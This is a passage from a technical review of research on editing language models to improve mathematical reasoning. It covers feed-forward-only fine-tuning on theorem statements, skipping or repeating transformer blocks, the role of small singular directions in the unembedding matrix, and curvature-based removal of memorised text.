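Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* that training only the feed-forward layers is a good way to improve a model's mathematics, which would be unexpected if those layers contained only shortcuts. Their first example of a shortcut is that models tend to accept that the Pythagorean theorem applies when a question mentions a "right angle", even if the triangle doesn't have one. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked problems can strengthen such associations. They instead used training texts that state when a theorem applies, how its terms correspond to the objects in a problem, and what follows from it.

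They used LoRA to fine-tune either all layers or only the feed-forward layers. The table gives the average of their published scores on six mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Original | Worked problems | Theorems, all layers | Theorems, feed-forward layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 32.6 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.6 | 27.0 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

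Training only the feed-forward layers works about as well on average. On MATH-500 it scores 1.0 to 2.2 points lower in all three models, but the test has only 500 problems. On GeoQA, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, it scores slightly higher in all three of the image-capable models tested.

Peng and colleagues show that feed-forward layers can learn to support better mathematics, which counts against a simple division in which these layers hold the shortcuts and attention does the reasoning. They also suggest that feed-forward layers are the main place where models encode theorems. Their main comparison can't establish this because it doesn't include a version that trains only the attention layers, which might also have matched the full result. Prakash and colleagues, for example, improved mathematical performance with updates that mostly changed attention weights. Hase and colleagues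 identified a further problem, which is that the place where training can add an ability may differ from the place where the model already had it.

### Skipping and repeating whole blocks

Skipping or repeating whole blocks of a model, not just their feed-forward layers, can also raise accuracy. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) left every weight unchanged and, for each question, searched for a sequence of skipped and repeated blocks that gave the right answer. On the easiest level of the DART-Math mathematics benchmark, this raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 10.0% to 84.2%.

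These scores are an upper limit that a user could not reach, because the search needs to know the correct answer. Luck alone can also produce high scores with enough attempts, since ten independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. After the search, all six models in the study scored exactly 95.8% on the multiple-choice test ARC-Easy, although their original scores ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. Identical scores would be unlikely if the search were uncovering each model's own ability. Perhaps the scoring program could never accept an answer to the remaining 4.2% of questions.

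A practical method has to choose the sequence without knowing the answer. In a second paper, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a small network to choose it from the question alone. The average gain over the unedited Llama 3.2 3B was about two points across the five levels of DART-Math.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026), a replication, confirmed that the search finds many successful sequences, but explained the trained network's gain differently. With the original prompt and data, the network helped only where the model's answers had the wrong format. A fixed sequence, chosen on validation questions and used for every test question, helped more. With a prompt that already produced the right format, the network's first choice was always the normal order of blocks. The fixed sequence gave a clear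 gain only in Qwen3-32B, for example from 51.6% to 62.0% on the second level, because it made the model answer before reaching the 50-token limit.

The fixed sequence is closest to LASER, which also chooses one edit on validation data and applies it to every test question. In both cases, changes in answer format can look like better reasoning. The successful sequences were also fragile. When a sequence of several changes corrected an error, undoing one of them brought the error back in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

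Repeating blocks may help small models more than large ones. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found that repeating a quarter of Qwen3-8B's blocks, without any training, raised GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models with and without repetition on the same data. Repetition raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's average score from 44.2% to 48.3%, but made no significant difference to the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Part of the small model's gain came from finishing more answers. Forcing the version without repetition to answer before it ran out of tokens raised its score to about 54%, although repetition still added 2.5 points when both versions were forced to answer.

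Each block contains both attention and a feed-forward layer, so these experiments can't show which type of layer is responsible. They do show that scores can improve after edits that aren't limited to feed-forward layers, and that a model can produce a different answer from the same stored weights, with no association deleted.

### Small components are not simply noise

Sharma and colleagues describe LASER as removing noise, but Staats and colleagues found in tests on Pythia that the smallest components of feed-forward matrices can matter more than mid-sized ones. A study of another matrix helps explain why.

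*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* examines the final matrix, which turns the last vector into logits. It compares two ways of measuring a change. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$, after subtracting the average change, and $p_t$ is the token's probability, then

$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2, \qquad F = \tfrac12 \sum_t p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2$$

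where $\bar\delta$ is the average change weighted by probability. $D$ counts every token equally. $F$ approximates the change in the model's prediction, and depends mostly on the few tokens that are likely to come next.

Suppose "Spain" and "the" each have a probability of 50%. If an edit moves their two logits by $\epsilon$ in opposite directions, $D$ is $2\epsilon^2$ and $F$ is $0.5\epsilon^2$. The same change to two tokens with probabilities of 0.1% each gives the same $D$, but $F$ is $0.001\epsilon^2$, or 500 times smaller. A small change in the logits can therefore matter if it affects the most likely tokens.

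The study tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by taking the part of the final vector that lies along the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values and replacing it with its average. Compared with random changes of the same length, this changed the logits less but increased the loss several times as much on average. The two most likely tokens tended to differ along these directions. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

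Ranking components by singular value was also a poor way to compress the matrix. In all ten models, removing the smallest 5%, 10% or 20% of components increased the loss more than removing random directions. When the researchers instead removed the 10% or 20% of directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction, the loss increased less than with random removal in all ten models.

This is a different matrix from the ones that LASER edits. No later layers can compensate for changes to it, as they can for most feed-forward layers, and the study did not test earlier layers. Still, the study shows how small components could matter greatly and yet be worth deleting on a particular task. If they help to decide between "Spain" and "the", removing them could correct some answers and spoil others. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 doesn't support a link between small components and harmful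 ones either, because the link fails even in the theorem's own setting when there are more than three ordinary tokens.

### Choosing directions by curvature

An alternative to singular values is to ask how sensitive the loss is to each direction in the weights. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $\epsilon$ in a given direction raises the average loss by about

$$\tfrac12\, c\, \epsilon^2$$

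where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. A direction that matters a little for every text can have a higher average curvature than one that matters greatly for a few. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has an average of 1, while a direction with a curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000, and none on the rest, has an average of 0.01. The second pattern is what we would expect from weights that store a particular memorised passage.

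*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses this idea to edit language models. It estimates curvature with an approximation called K-FAC, ranks the directions by curvature, and removes the flatter ones. This suppressed memorised text better than a strong competing method optimised specifically for forgetting. The study also used truncation by singular value, the operation behind LASER, to suppress memorisation.

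Logical reasoning, fact recall and arithmetic depended on high- and low-curvature components to different degrees. Arithmetic relied on components more like those used for memorised text, while logical reasoning relied on components more like those used for other text. Removing memorised passages may therefore be more likely to harm arithmetic than logical reasoning, though many benchmarks count both as reasoning.

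This doesn't necessarily mean that models memorise sums. The study mentions that low-curvature directions could hold either narrow rules, like the ones Nikankin and colleagues found, or a precise and sophisticated mechanism that ordinary text rarely requires. Either would have low curvature on average. The curvature estimates are also approximate, and the directions with the lowest curvature, which matter most for this edit, are the hardest to measure reliably.

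Curvature also separates two kinds of shortcut, memorised passages and common word patterns. Memorising a passage helps with very few texts, but predicting "the" after "in" helps with a great many, so the direction behind that prediction should have high curvature. If so, an edit that removes flat directions would erase the passage but keep the word pattern. LASER seems to have a different effect in GPT-J, where removing small components weakened the preference for generic words. Measuring the curvature of those components would show whether they are important for ordinary text, or whether other parts of the model can predict "the" without them.
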